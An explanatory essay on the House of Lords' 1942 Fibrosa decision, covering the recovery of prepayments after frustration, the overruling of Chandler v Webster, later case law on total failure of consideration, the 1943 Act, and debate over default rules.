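Lord Wright generalized this, saying that "any civilized system of law is bound to provide remedies" for unjust enrichment, where someone keeps money or a benefit that it is against conscience for him to keep. He placed such remedies in a third category beside contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). Lawyers still quote this passage, and Halberda thinks it is the real reason the case matters, although it went further than the decision required. The other judges mostly relied on the narrower point that English law had long allowed people to recover money paid for nothing. Lord Russell said that the Roman and Scottish doctrine of restitution had no place in English law.

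Lord Wright also explained when the duty to repay arises. Fibrosa had paid on the basis that Fairbairn would perform, so Fairbairn was entitled to hold the £1,000 while performance remained possible. The event that made performance impossible ended the contract and, at the same moment, Fairbairn's right to keep the money. "As frustration is automatic," Lord Wright said, the claim for the money "follows automatically". As in *Hirji Mulji*, neither side had to make a choice.

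This can leave a payee owing money without knowing it, especially when delay is the frustrating event. Even in Fibrosa, the House of Lords did not fix the day the contract ended. Fibrosa's agents asked for the refund four days after Britain declared war, which was before the Germans took Gdynia on either date given for its fall. A precise date would have made little difference to Fibrosa, except perhaps to the interest it was claiming.

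### Lord Atkin's horse and the missing £600

Lord Atkin illustrated the problem with another sale of a horse. B buys a horse from A for £50, payable at once. A is to deliver it in a month. Until then A still owns the horse, and B pays him a weekly sum for its keep. The horse dies after a fortnight.

Both men are excused from the delivery. B still has to pay for the fortnight's keep, because that debt arose before the horse died. Lord Atkin thought that most people, lawyers or not, would say that B should get the £50 back, "having had nothing for it".

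In this example, one contract produces both results. A still has his accrued right to the cost of the keep, because the parties had priced it separately and A had fed the horse for two weeks. B recovers his prepayment because A never delivered the horse.

In *Chandler v Webster* the Court of Appeal had also made Chandler pay the £41 15s he still owed for the room. Lord Atkin agreed that Webster's right to this sum had accrued before the procession was abandoned, but said the court should still have rejected Webster's claim, because Chandler could have recovered the money as soon as he paid it, like the £100. Courts will not order a payment that would have to go straight back, and this defence is called circuity of action. Lord Atkin cited a Latin maxim to this effect, which Lord Dunedin had used in an earlier case.

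The same reasoning applies to the £600 that Fibrosa should have paid with its order but didn't. The law report records no counterclaim for it, so the House of Lords did not have to decide the point, but Lord Wright thought Chandler should have won on both sums. An accrued debt therefore survives frustration only if the debtor could not have reclaimed the money after paying it. B must pay for the keep because he received what the money was for. Fibrosa had received no machines, so Fairbairn could not have claimed the £600.

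Lord Atkin thus treated overdue debts like money already paid, as Channell J had, but reached the opposite result. After *Fibrosa*, a payer who has received nothing no longer owes the overdue debt.

### An exception or a principle

Lord Macmillan described two ways a legal system can respond when an accident ends a contract. It can leave each party where it stood, on the view that accidents are no concern of the law. Or it can try to restore the parties to their positions before the contract by making each give back what it received. He found the broadest version of the second approach in a 1672 treatise by the German jurist Pufendorf, who thought that a person who could not return what he had received, or its value, should at least do his best to save the other from loss.

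He thought neither response could be completely just. Leaving the parties alone may give one of them a large gain at the other's expense, and he called this "a confession of impotence". Trying to undo everything fails too, because some of what they have done cannot be undone. In his view, English law first left the parties alone and was then softened in one respect, so that money paid for something never received had to be returned.

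On that view, *Fibrosa* is an exception to the rule that the loss lies where it falls. Lord Porter instead kept the rule but reinterpreted it. He said that it fixes the parties' rights when performance becomes impossible, and that those rights may include the payer's right to a refund. On this reading, who bears the loss depends almost entirely on the rest of the law. Lord Wright treated the refund as one example of a wider principle against unjust enrichment.

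These views lead to the same result for Fibrosa, but they would lead to different results for someone who had supplied work instead of money. If the refund is an exception for payments, a builder in the position of Appleby's firm gains nothing from it. If it rests on unjust enrichment, someone who received useful work might have to pay for it. Lord Wright said a complete system of law should recognise such claims, as American law did, but he was not sure how far English law had accepted them.

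### Payments that are meant to be final

Lord Roche gave the most weight to the parties' terms. He too kept the maxim, and said that the loss falls where the contract puts it. If the parties meant a payment to be final, the payer cannot recover it, because he has agreed to part with the money even if the other side never performs. Freight paid in advance was the standard example. If they meant it only as a payment on account of the price, it is provisional, and the payer can recover it if he receives nothing.

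Lord Roche regarded the £1,000 as provisional because it was part of one lump sum for finished machines. He accepted that paying early gave Fairbairn some security that Fibrosa would complete the purchase, and might have helped to finance the work, but he still considered it only a payment on account. Lord Porter likewise distinguished paying for a thing from paying for the chance that it may happen.

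According to Halberda, the historian Paul Mitchell disagrees with this reading of the contract. In July 1939 war in Poland was almost certain. Fairbairn's standard terms required payment only after delivery, but the company departed from them for this order. Mitchell infers that the £1,600 was non-refundable and was meant to protect Fairbairn against doing the work without being paid. Fairbairn's counsel had argued much the same in the House of Lords.

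The change from the standard terms is good evidence that Fairbairn was worried, but it is less clear that Fibrosa had agreed to bear the risk. Clause 7 of the contract mentioned war and gave Fairbairn more time, and a seller who wanted to keep the deposit if war came could have said so there. Fairbairn also seems to have done its "considerable work" while £600 of the deposit that was supposed to protect it was still unpaid.

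### An easy case on its facts

Nobody seems to know whether Fibrosa ever got its money. Mitchell thinks the wartime ban on paying enemies made the judgment worthless in practice. Halberda replies that a licence to sue would be pointless if the winner could not be paid, and suggests that nothing more was heard of the case because Fairbairn had repaid the £1,000. Viscount Simon's speech slightly supports Mitchell's view, because he said the Trading with the Enemy Act would still govern any payment to Fibrosa if the company was an enemy.

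Lord Roche explained why the decision was fair to both companies, at least on paper. Fairbairn itself had said that it could sell the partly completed machines without loss, so Fibrosa would have its money and Fairbairn would have machines worth what they had cost. Halberda says that Fairbairn did sell them, but Lord Roche said only that it could. Fairbairn's statement is a little surprising, since Viscount Simon described the machines as "of a special kind".

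This makes *Fibrosa* a poor test of whether the new rule is fair, because there was hardly any loss to allocate. Suppose instead that Fairbairn had spent £900 on machines that no one else wanted and that would fetch £100 as scrap. The table compares the two sets of facts under the old rule and the new one, leaving out any profit Fairbairn hoped to make.

| Rule | Machines saleable without loss | £900 of work, worth £100 as scrap |
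|---|---|---|
| *Chandler*: the seller keeps the £1,000 | Fairbairn gains £1,000. Fibrosa loses £1,000 | Fairbairn gains £200. Fibrosa loses £1,000 |
| *Fibrosa*: the seller returns the £1,000 | Neither gains or loses | Fairbairn loses £800. Fibrosa loses nothing |

On the real facts, the old rule would have left Fairbairn £1,000 better off. If the machines had been unsaleable, £800 would have been lost to the war whatever a court decided, and the new rule would have put all of that loss on the seller.

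The judges of the House of Lords acknowledged this. Viscount Simon warned that a seller who had to return the money might be left "at a grave disadvantage". The seller might have spent as much as the prepayment or more, or have nearly finished the work and be left with it. Lord Wright said that the rule "works a rough justice" and dated from "more primitive times". Lord Porter thought that either rule would sometimes be harsh on one side, and concluded that he had to ignore hardship in individual cases and apply legal principle.

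Lord Atkin said that a seller who has to return the money is no worse off than if he had never received any. That's true if he would have done the work anyway. But a seller may ask for money in advance because he won't start without it, and if he has spent it on the buyer's order, having to return it leaves him much worse off than if the buyer had never paid.

A court could deal with this by letting the seller deduct his expenses. The older cases were little help, because in *Ashpitel v Sercombe* the court had refused to deduct what the railway's directors had spent unless the investor had agreed to the spending. Viscount Simon noted that the common law did not divide up a prepayment, although Parliament had allowed courts to divide a new partner's premium when the partnership ended early. According to Halberda, Polish law in 1939 would have given Fibrosa its money back with an allowance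 for Fairbairn's expenses. An official committee that included Lord Wright had recommended something similar for England that same year, but the war interrupted work on legislation.

Scholars have since criticised the Lords for not making the change themselves. Lord Porter had said that, without an Act of Parliament, he could not tell how much a court should award or on what principle. The machines could supposedly be sold at no loss, so the judges had no figures to work with and no particular need to work out an award.

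Members of Parliament took up the problem within three days. In Hansard's *HC Deb 18 June 1942 vol 380 cc1682-3* (1942), Sir John Mellor asked for a law to divide prepaid money fairly and suggested that until then the decision would cause nearly as much hardship as it prevented. The Attorney-General, Sir Donald Somervell, replied that this was "a matter of opinion". He was considering legislation but could not say when he would decide. On 30 June, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1942 vol 381 cc12-3* (1942), another member asked whether the Board of Trade's wartime advice to Lloyd's about refunding insurance premiums was now wrong. The minister, Hugh Dalton, said the insurers were already considering what the decision meant for their contracts.

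## What still lies where it falls after Fibrosa

Lord Russell decided for Fibrosa, but he thought the decision changed very little. He said the rule that the loss lies where it falls could no longer stop a payer who had received nothing from getting his money back, but unless Parliament intervened, it would "apply in all other respects". Neither side would be able to recover its expenses, and a payer who had received some of what he was paying for would still get no refund.

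Lord Atkin accepted that this could be hard on either party. One might have nearly finished an expensive job and get no compensation. The other might have paid the whole price and received only "a slender part" of what it was for, and also get no compensation.

### Expenses and unfinished work

Lord Russell knew of no principle that would let one party charge the other for money it had spent or debts it had taken on to perform the contract. Suppose Fairbairn had ordered £200 of special steel from a Sheffield mill for the flax machines. The war made it illegal to deliver the machines to Gdynia, but the mill could still have delivered the steel to Leeds. Fairbairn would have had to pay for the steel and could not have charged Fibrosa for it.

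The promoters in *Taylor v Caldwell* would also still have lost their £58 under the new rule.

Lord Porter pointed out that a manufacturer who had taken no deposit could not demand the price in either England or Scotland if the contract ended before delivery, even if he had finished the article. After *Fibrosa*, a manufacturer who had to return a deposit was in the same position, although he had tried to protect himself by taking one.

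*Fibrosa* also left the rule in *Appleby v Myers* unchanged, so a worker whose price was due on completion still got nothing for an unfinished job. The rule is easiest to criticise when the work survives. Suppose a government order stops a builder halfway through an extension that he was to be paid for at the end. The owner keeps the new foundations and walls and owes nothing for them. If the owner had paid £400 in advance and the builder had not started, the builder would have to return all of it. One practical reason for the difference is that a court would have to decide what half an extension is worth, whereas £400 needs no valuation. That difficulty is a poor reason for giving the builder nothing.

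### Paying for something and getting part of it

In *Whincup v Hughes (Executrix)*, decided in January 1871, a father had paid a watchmaker a premium to take his son as an apprentice for six years, but the watchmaker died after one. The Court of Common Pleas held that the father could not recover any of the premium from the watchmaker's estate. He had paid a single sum for all six years, and his son had been taught for one of them, so the failure of consideration was only partial.

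A refund in proportion to time would have given the father five-sixths of his money. That may be too generous, since a master probably does most of his teaching early and gets most of the useful work out of an apprentice towards the end, but it is hard to believe that the father should have got nothing back.

In *French Marine v Compagnie Napolitaine d'Eclairage et de Chauffage par le Gaz*, the House of Lords applied the same rule to shipping. The month's hire had fallen due on 10 August, six days before the government requisitioned the ship, and the owners were entitled to all of it. Their counsel conceded that if the charterers had handed the ship back at a British coal port on the 16th, in the ordinary course of the contract, they could have recovered the hire for the rest of the month. Lord Dunedin said this argument had much moved him, but he decided that hire paid in advance was a real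 payment and not just a deposit. Requisition was not among the events that the charter said would stop the hire. The House also did not want to upset an earlier decision that shipowners and charterers had long used to settle their accounts.

Lord Sumner gave a simpler reason, that the charterers had used the ship for part of the month. Lord Atkin relied on this in *Fibrosa* to explain why *French Marine* did not prevent the Lords from overruling *Chandler v Webster*.

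It can be unclear whether a payer has received anything. Lord Porter thought that *Blakeley v Muller*, one of the coronation cases, might be an example of part performance, but he did not say what the hirer had received. He also said *Chandler* was wrong unless there had been some part performance that he couldn't find in the report. If Webster had let Chandler into the room on 20 June to start building his stand, for example, Webster could have argued that Chandler had received a little of what he was paying for and should therefore lose all £141 15s.

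### How a small delivery changes the result

A buyer agrees to pay £1,000 for some work. In most versions of the example, he pays £400 in advance. The seller spends £300 on the job before an outside event ends the contract, and can't resell anything it has made or bought. The £300 includes the cost of any work the seller has delivered. The table ignores lost profits and assumes that the parties did not agree that the £400 was final.

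| Position when the contract ends | *Chandler v Webster* | *Fibrosa*, with a strict test of total failure |
|---|---|---|
| £400 prepaid, nothing delivered | Buyer £400 down, seller £100 up | Buyer level, seller £300 down |
| £400 prepaid, work worth £100 delivered | Buyer £300 down, seller £100 up | Buyer £300 down, seller £100 up |
| Nothing prepaid, nothing delivered | Buyer level, seller £300 down | Buyer level, seller £300 down |
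| Nothing prepaid, work worth £100 delivered, whole price due at the end | Buyer £100 up, seller £300 down | Buyer £100 up, seller £300 down |

*Fibrosa* changes the result only in the top row, where the event wasted £300 and the decision moves that loss from the buyer to the seller.

Under *Fibrosa*, delivering £100 worth of work makes the seller £400 better off, because it no longer has to return the deposit. The buyer ends up £300 worse off, although he now has something useful. Even if the work delivered were worth only £1, the buyer would be £399 down and the seller still £100 up.

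The common law refunds the whole deposit if the buyer has received no part of what it was paying for, and otherwise refunds nothing. A seller who knows the rule therefore has a reason to hand something over early, and a buyer has a reason to refuse anything until the job is complete. They might also argue about whether a set of drawings was part of what the buyer was paying for or just a step towards making it.

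The result is different if the contract is divisible. Lord Porter accepted that a payer can recover the money paid for a separate part of the contract if that part has wholly failed, as the turpentine buyer did in *Rugg v Minett*. If the parties had priced the delivered work separately at £100, the buyer could recover the other £300. He would then break even, and the seller would lose £200. But this depends on how the parties set the price, and many people agree a single price because it's simpler.

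### Payments that are final anyway

If the buyer in the example had agreed that the £400 payment was final, the seller would keep it, and the top row of the table would show the same figures as under *Chandler*.

The best-known payment that cannot be recovered is freight paid in advance. In *Byrne v Schiller* (1871) the judges applied this old rule again, apparently with reluctance. Cockburn CJ called it "founded on an erroneous principle and anything but satisfactory". Montague Smith J explained it as an implied term of the contract. A few years later, in *Allison v Bristol Marine Insurance*, the House of Lords gave weight to the fact that merchants usually insured such freight and shipowners made an allowance for the cost.

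Other countries did not follow the rule against recovering advance freight. In *Lawson v. Worms* (1856), a Californian judge said that American and continental law let the charterer recover advance freight when the ship was lost. After reading the English cases, he doubted that English law differed. In an Indian appeal on Indian Kanoon, concerning 6,600 rupees paid under a charter, one judge called the rule "peculiar to the English Law". The other judge avoided the rule by reasoning that the money could not be freight, because nobody had loaded the ship or tried to, and he thought the charterer should have it back.

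Parties can also set their own rule in the contract. In *Sigalas and Another v. Schweizerische Reederei A.G* (1942), the charterers had to pay hire every 90 days in advance, and it was "non-returnable ship lost or not lost". The charter in *Court Line, Ltd. v. Dant & Russell, Inc* (1939) had the opposite clause, common in time charters, under which the owners return "money paid in advance and not earned" if the ship is lost. This clause mentions only the loss of the ship, so charterers who lost the ship to a requisition would need another argument to recover advance hire.

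### How total a failure has to be

Since 1942 lawyers have looked for ways round the requirement that the failure of consideration be total. Hardly any of the leading cases involve frustration. Most are about breach, invalid contracts or loans that went wrong, so they show how a court might reason after a frustrating event but do not settle the question.

One method is to define carefully what the payer was meant to get. legalguide.ie's *Total Failure of Performance* reprints several cases that do this. In *Rowland v Divall* (1923), a dealer bought a car, and he and his customer used it for about four months before the police took it away as stolen. The dealer recovered the whole price. The months of use did not count, because he had paid to own the car and had never owned it. In *Yeoman Credit v Apps* (1962), a man hired a car that ran very badly and kept it for five or six months. He could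 not recover his payments because he had lawful possession, which was part of what he had agreed to pay for, even if it was worth very little to him.

The Court of Appeal used the same method in 2016, after contractors had done poor work on Yeovil Town's football pitches. According to Edwards, in *Failed consideration and additional damages*, it held that the club had bargained for work done with reasonable care and skill. The National Archives judgment records that the contractors worked on the pitches from 6 to 11 June 2012, but there could still be a total failure of consideration if the club was paying for good work and received only bad work.

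The High Court of Australia was stricter in *Baltic Shipping v Dillon* (1993). Mrs Dillon had paid $2,205 for a fourteen-day cruise on the *Mikhail Lermontov*. The ship sank after eight full days, and the company refunded only part of the fare. The trial judge awarded her the remaining $1,417.50, reasoning that the disaster had "entirely negated" the pleasant days before it. The New South Wales Court of Appeal agreed, and compared her to a customer who orders a pair of shoes and receives only one.

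Mason CJ rejected both reasons. The passenger had visited several ports, and the sinking did not change that. The comparison with shoes failed to distinguish a claim for payment from a claim for a refund. A shoemaker who is to be paid on completion can't demand half the price for one shoe, but it does not follow that a customer who has paid in advance and keeps the one shoe can have all his money back. Mason CJ thought passengers obviously shouldn't get a full refund if the engines failed on the last leg and they had to fly home.

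That example is persuasive against a full refund but much weaker against a partial one. Mrs Dillon could also claim damages, because the company had admitted negligence. Nobody is at fault when a contract is frustrated, so a passenger in her position would have had only the claim for the fare.

The result is less drastic when a court splits the payment into parts. In *Goss and others v Laurence George Chilcott*, a finance company lent a married couple in New Zealand money on a mortgage. The wife's brother, who worked for the company, altered the mortgage document without permission, which released the couple from it. The couple had already paid some interest, but the Privy Council (1996) held that the company could still recover the loan. It treated the interest as separate from the capital, and the company's basis for lending the capital had failed completely because the couple had repaid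 none of it. Lord Goff added that even if they had repaid some capital, the company could have recovered the rest, since subtracting one sum from another is easy.

Hobhouse J had already done that sort of subtraction at the trial of a test case about interest-rate swaps. According to figures reproduced by Trans-Lex, a bank had paid Islington council £2.5 million under a swap agreement that turned out to be void, and the council had paid back £1,354,474.07. He awarded the bank the difference, about £1.15 million. When the case reached the House of Lords as *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), Lord Goff noted that restitution lawyers had long wished to escape the "unfortunate effects" of what he called the "so-called rule" that the failure must be total.

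The Australian courts went further in *Roxborough v Rothmans* (2001). Tobacco retailers had paid a wholesaler a price that included a sum for a state tax. The tax turned out to be unconstitutional, and the wholesaler had not paid it to the state. The retailers recovered the tax element even though they had received all their tobacco. Cunnington, in *Failure of basis*, thinks this went too far, because the retailers had paid for a quantity of tobacco and received it. He would still allow a refund after a partial failure wherever the payer can fairly easily give credit for what he received.

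In the £1,000 example, Cunnington's approach would return £300 of the £400 to a buyer who had received £100 worth of work. The buyer would break even and the seller would lose £200. If the delivery was worth £1, the buyer would get £399 back. This removes the jump, although the seller still bears most of its wasted expense.

Wilmot-Smith (2013), in *Reconsidering "Total" Failure*, argues instead that judges have misunderstood the word "total". On his reading, a substantial failure is enough for the payer to recover. He thinks Bovill CJ got this wrong in the watchmaker's case. Part of the appeal of this reading is that the outcome depends less on the accident of which side had to perform first.

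Some of the older language fits his reading. Mason CJ wrote that a payer can't recover if he has received "any substantial part" of the expected benefit, although he added that "any part" would defeat the claim. Lord Atkin's remark about the payer who has received "but a slender part" is much harder to reconcile with it. Wilmot-Smith's argument looks doubtful as an account of what judges said in 1942, but it is a sensible proposal. It would not remove the jump, since a court would still have to decide when a failure stopped being substantial. But if the payer also gave credit for what he had received, the jump would come later and be smaller.

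Courts have still used these methods in more recent appeals. In a case from the Cayman Islands, a man bought several lots of land by instalments, used them for his business for many years and then refused to complete. When the dispute reached the Privy Council (2023), everyone accepted that the sellers had to return the principal, but the parties disagreed about the interest he had paid while in possession. According to Mourant, a law firm in the case, the Court of Appeal had found a total failure of consideration even for the interest, but had made the buyer allow for the rental value of the land, up to the amount of that interest. A court could reach a similar result more directly by saying that the interest was the price of time and possession, and that he had received both.

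### When the contract has already placed the risk

The word "total" matters less if a court asks what the parties understood the payment or the work to be for. In *Barnes (as former Court Appointed Receiver) v The Eastenders Group and another* (2014), a court had put a receiver in charge of a group of companies at the request of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), and later set the order aside. The receiver had done his work expecting to take his fees from the companies' assets. New Law Journal reports that the Supreme Court made the CPS pay him because the basis of his appointment had totally failed. The failure counted as total even though he had done the work and the CPS had got the receiver it asked for.

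*Barnes* matters to workers because the claim was for services rather than money. A builder stopped by a frustrating event could similarly argue that he had worked on the basis that he would be able to finish and be paid. That argument would be reasonable if the owner still had useful walls. But the builder may have agreed to be paid only on completion, as Appleby's firm had.

Courts have given weight to such terms in recent decisions. In *Barton v Morris* (2023), Mr Barton was to receive £1.2 million if a buyer he introduced paid £6.5 million for a property called Nash House. The buyer paid £6 million, and the contract did not cover a sale below £6.5 million. The Supreme Court held by three to two that Mr Barton was owed nothing. His promised fee, rather like Cutter's thirty guineas, was far larger than an ordinary agent's, and the majority refused to use unjust enrichment to award him a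 smaller one.

The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of a payment in *Dargamo Holdings Limited v Avonwick Holdings Limited* (2021). The buyers said that part of the price they had paid for one company's shares was really for other assets, which they never received. Their claim failed because, under the written contract, the price was for the shares, which they had received.

In both cases, though, the contract was still in force or had been fully performed. Frustration applies only when the parties have not provided for the event, so a court is more likely to find a gap for restitution to fill. The court still has to be careful, because a contract that does not provide for the event may still make clear who was to bear the cost until the work was complete.

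### Whether a seller can say that it has spent the money

In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords recognised a general defence of change of position. Someone who has received money in good faith need not return all of it if his circumstances have changed so much that repayment would be unfair. *Restitution* (Barry, 2024) presents this as a defence to claims in unjust enrichment, which is how Lord Wright had described Fibrosa's claim. A seller who has spent the deposit therefore now has an argument that Fairbairn did not have.

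If the defence worked, the seller in the first row of the table could keep £300 of the £400 and return £100. The seller would break even and the buyer would lose £300. So the defence would move the whole loss back to the buyer, at least as long as the deposit covered the seller's expenses. If the seller had taken no deposit, the defence would not help it, because it would have nothing to keep.

The main objection is that a seller who takes money on account knows it has not earned it yet. In *Goss* the couple had passed the loan to the wife's brother and could not get it back from him. The Privy Council rejected their defence of change of position because they had always known they would have to repay the finance company and had taken the risk that he would not pay them. A seller is in a better position than a borrower, who expects to repay in any event, because a seller expects to keep the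 money if it does the work. But a seller who could see that war was coming, as Fairbairn probably could in July 1939, looks more like someone who took a risk.

The older cases, including *Ashpitel v Sercombe* and *Fibrosa* itself, also weigh against letting a payee deduct its expenses. They were decided long before *Lipkin Gorman*, so they may not settle the question. A seller would still have to show that it incurred the expenses because of the payment. If it would have bought the same materials without a deposit, the deposit did not change its position.

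No appellate court seems to have decided whether the defence of change of position is available after frustration at common law. It probably should be available for money that a seller spent in reliance on the deposit and can't recover by selling what it made. The case against allowing the defence would be stronger if the price was meant to compensate the seller for the risk of losing that money.

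### Where these rules still apply

For most English contracts, Parliament replaced these rules with the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*, which covers contracts discharged on or after 1 July 1943. A payer can recover money paid before the discharge even if he has received something in return, and sums already due cease to be payable. The court may let the payee keep or recover something for its expenses, but never more than it had been paid or was owed before the discharge. In the first row of the table, that limit is £300. Someone who has received a valuable benefit other than money may have to pay a just sum for it. A contract term meant to cover the event prevails over the Act. As under the old rule, a seller who was owed nothing before the discharge and has conferred no benefit still bears all its own expenses.

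The Act does not apply to the following contracts:

- Charters of a ship for a voyage, and other contracts to carry goods by sea. The rule about advance freight therefore survives. The Act does cover time charters, so the result in *French Marine* would no longer follow automatically.
- Insurance contracts.
- Sales of specific goods that come to an end because the goods have perished.

The exclusion for perished goods has an odd result. If a buyer pays in advance for a particular horse and it dies before the risk passes to him, the seller must return the whole price and can't ask to keep any of it to cover the cost of shoeing the horse. If the government requisitions the same horse, the Act applies and the seller can ask to keep some of the price for that cost. The Act would also apply to *Fibrosa*, because the machines never perished.

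The position varies outside England and Wales. Northern Ireland has its own statute, the *Frustrated Contracts Act (Northern Ireland) 1947*, and Singapore has the *Frustrated Contracts Act 1959* (Singapore Statutes Online), with much the same exclusions. Scotland has no equivalent and relies on its own law of restitution, because the 1943 Act applies only to contracts governed by English law. The Republic of Ireland also appears to have no general statute. In Australia, New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia have legislated, but Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania have not. The outcome of a frustrated contract in Brisbane may therefore still depend on whether the payer received anything before it ended, while the same contract in Sydney would usually come under a statute.

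## Is leaving losses where they fall a good default rule?

In both Brisbane and Sydney, a buyer and a seller can write their own term about who keeps a deposit if an outside event ends their contract. The legal rules about the deposit therefore matter mainly to parties who wrote no such term. Lawyers call these default rules because they apply unless the parties agree otherwise. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. Fairbairn, for example, could not have contracted out of the wartime ban on delivering machines to a port held by Germany.

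FindLaw's overview distinguishes two purposes of default rules. A majoritarian default copies the term most parties would have agreed, which saves them the trouble of writing it. An information-forcing default is one that a better-informed party will dislike, which gives that party a reason to raise the matter. For example, if carriers owe only ordinary compensation for lost parcels, someone posting a valuable manuscript has to tell the carrier that it is valuable.

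A general default also has to work in many different trades. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, observe that courts can apply the traditional common-law defaults almost without regard to context. Their example is the market measure of damages. If a seller fails to deliver timber priced at £100 when the market price is £130, the court can award the buyer £30 without knowing anything about the timber trade.

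The rule in *Chandler v Webster* does well by that standard, because a judge needed to know only the date of the frustrating event and the sums that had fallen due before it. After *Fibrosa*, the judge also had to ask whether the payer had received anything in return. Under the 1943 Act, the judge may also have to consider what the payee spent, what benefit each side received, and what would be just.

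### The defence that Fairbairn's counsel offered

Valentine Holmes and G. O. Slade, who argued Fairbairn's case in the House of Lords, said that businesses could easily understand and apply the rule in *Chandler*, and that it did rough justice where some hardship was inevitable. They called it the best rule that judges, as distinct from Parliament, could have devised, more or less conceding that Parliament might do better.

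The maxim is short, but neither company seems to have had it in mind in September 1939. Fibrosa's agents asked for the £1,000 back as though a refund were a matter of course. Fairbairn refused because it had done considerable work, although under *Chandler* it could have kept the money even if it had done none. Two letters are weak evidence of what businesses in general expected, but both companies apparently assumed that it mattered whether Fairbairn had done anything in return for the money.

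The claim that the rule was easy to apply is stronger. Nobody had to value a half-built machine, the sort of exercise Collins MR had thought impossible to do accurately. But a judge still had to find the date of frustration, which can be the hardest question in a delay case, and the date on which each sum fell due. In Chandler v Webster, Wright J and the Court of Appeal disagreed about whether a letter made the last £41 15s due before the procession.

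"Rough justice" is the weakest of these claims. It implies that the errors are small or tend to cancel out, but an owner who has taken £400 for a window and spent nothing is £400 ahead, while a seller who has spent £300 and taken no deposit is £300 behind. These errors might roughly balance over the years for a firm with hundreds of contracts, some paid early and some late, but they could not for Chandler, who hired only one room.

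Counsel also pointed to businesses' long reliance on the rule, especially since the war began. The House had accepted a similar argument about advance hire in *French Marine v Compagnie Napolitaine d'Eclairage et de Chauffage par le Gaz*. Viscount Simon called such considerations weighty but thought it more important to correct a mistaken principle before it spread to other parts of the law.

Reliance on a rule is a reason not to change it suddenly, whatever the rule is. It is now an argument for keeping *Fibrosa*, because English lawyers have known about that decision for more than eighty years.

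### Would any two business people agree to it?

Lord Atkin had objected to *Chandler* twenty years before *Fibrosa*. According to Viscount Simon, he expressed doubt that any two business people would agree to the rule while sitting as Atkin LJ in *Russkoe Obschestvo d'Lia Izgstovlenia Snariadov i'Voennick Pripassov v. John Stirk & Sons* (1922, Lloyd's Law Reports), a case about lathes sold for Russia.

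Atkin LJ's doubt goes too far if taken literally, because merchants paid freight in advance for centuries knowing that they would lose it if the ship sank. But they could allow for that risk in the price or insure against it. His doubt is much more plausible about people who pay part of a price early without discussing what happens if the deal collapses. Chandler, for example, would presumably have refused or asked for a large discount if he had been asked on 10 June 1902 to pay £141 15s for a room with no procession outside it.

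Atkin LJ was in effect testing *Chandler* as a majoritarian default. The difficulty with his test is that it doesn't identify a replacement.

The Law Revision Committee, on which Lord Wright sat, recommended in its Seventh Interim Report of 1939 that the payer should get the money back, with an allowance for the payee's expenses. Fairbairn's counsel referred the House of Lords to this report, although it gave them little support. Hansard records that Sir John Mellor also relied on the Committee's recommendations when he asked for legislation after the decision.

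Two sensible businesses might well prefer an allowance for expenses to an all-or-nothing rule. But somebody has to check the expenses. The seller may have claimed part of the factory's rent, or the wages of staff it would have employed anyway, and it may be able to reuse some of the materials.

The allowance also comes out of the prepayment, so a seller who took no prepayment gets nothing. The payment date therefore still matters under the Committee's proposal, though less than before.

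### Planning before the event

Victor Goldberg, a contract scholar at Columbia Law School, thinks the reformers made things worse. In his 2011 article *After Frustration: Three Cheers for Chandler v. Webster*, he argues that English and American law both focus on justice after the event when they should focus on planning before it. He thinks the resulting default rules are hard to interpret and somewhat sticky, meaning that parties tend to keep them even when another term would suit them better.

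Goldberg (2015) says in *A Crib Sheet for Contracts Profs* that the proper default would award neither restitution nor reliance, so the payer would get no refund and the payee could not claim its expenses.

The argument for putting planning first is strong. A judge can only move the loss from one party to the other, because it has already happened by the time of a lawsuit. Before the frustrating event, the parties can still change the price, delay a payment, buy insurance or decide not to make the contract.

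Suppose an owner with no expenses wants £100 for a window, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the procession will be cancelled. If he can keep the money whatever happens, he can charge £100. If he has to refund it after a cancellation, he must charge about £102.04 to do as well on average, because he will keep the money only 98 times in 100. The hirer then pays £2.04 for a right to a refund. A hirer who can insure more cheaply elsewhere, or doesn't mind the risk, would rather pay £100. As long as both of them know the rule and can estimate the risk, neither rule is unfair to them.

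That condition is demanding. A hirer who pays £100 believing he will get it back if the contract is frustrated has taken on a risk without getting a discount for it.

Goldberg's wider work treats the right to end a contract as an option that one party can sell to the other. His examples include pay-or-play clauses in the film business (a studio pays a performer even if it doesn't use him), severance pay, clauses for ending a lease early, and a publisher's option not to publish. The party who wants the option pays for the other's reliance on the deal. One could read an ordinary payment schedule the same way, so that if £250 falls due on 1 May and the project collapses on 2 May, the £250 is the price of stopping then. But a studio that signs a pay-or-play clause knows it is buying an option, whereas Chandler's letter only said that the money was due.

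Goldberg has also found that insurers sold thousands of policies in the six months before the coronation procession. He concludes that the parties could reasonably have contemplated its postponement, contrary to what the courts assumed. This supports Romer LJ's doubts in *Krell v Henry*. But it is a better argument for making Henry pay the full £75 than for letting Krell keep only £25, and full payment fits Goldberg's preference for a narrow doctrine of excuse. The insurance sales also don't show which party should have bought insurance, since a hirer could insure what he had paid and an owner could insure what he hoped to earn.

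Goldberg's most direct reply to Atkin LJ comes from actual contracts for work on existing buildings. He found that they replace the American rule in the *Restatement* with the rule in *Chandler*.

The rule's appeal is easy to see in the Kansas warehouse case. Under *Chandler*, the contractor would have been left with nothing if the fire had come the day before his first $600 fell due and with $600 if it had come the day after, so nobody would have had to argue about which steel rods he had attached to the building.

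### Whether the building contracts answer Atkin LJ

They do show that some business people agree to the rule. They are also better evidence than silence would be, because parties who write nothing get something like the *Restatement* rule in most American states, so anyone who prefers *Chandler* has to say so. Goldberg (2014) explains why silence is such weak evidence. Even in million-dollar deals, the paperwork often consists of two printed forms with conflicting terms on the back, and the parties apparently would rather rely on a default than negotiate.

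But the rule in *Chandler* is much milder in a typical building contract than it was for Chandler, because builders are commonly paid in stages. Suppose a contractor agrees to do six months' work for £12,000, at an even rate, and the building burns down halfway through the fourth month, when he has done £7,000 worth of work. The table shows what each side loses if the payments stay where they are, counting the work at its contract price and ignoring any insurance.

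| When the price is due | Paid before the fire | Result under *Chandler* |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 at the end of each month | £6,000 | Contractor is unpaid for £1,000 of work |
| All on signing | £12,000 | Owner has paid £5,000 for work nobody did |
| All on completion | Nothing | Contractor is unpaid for £7,000 of work |

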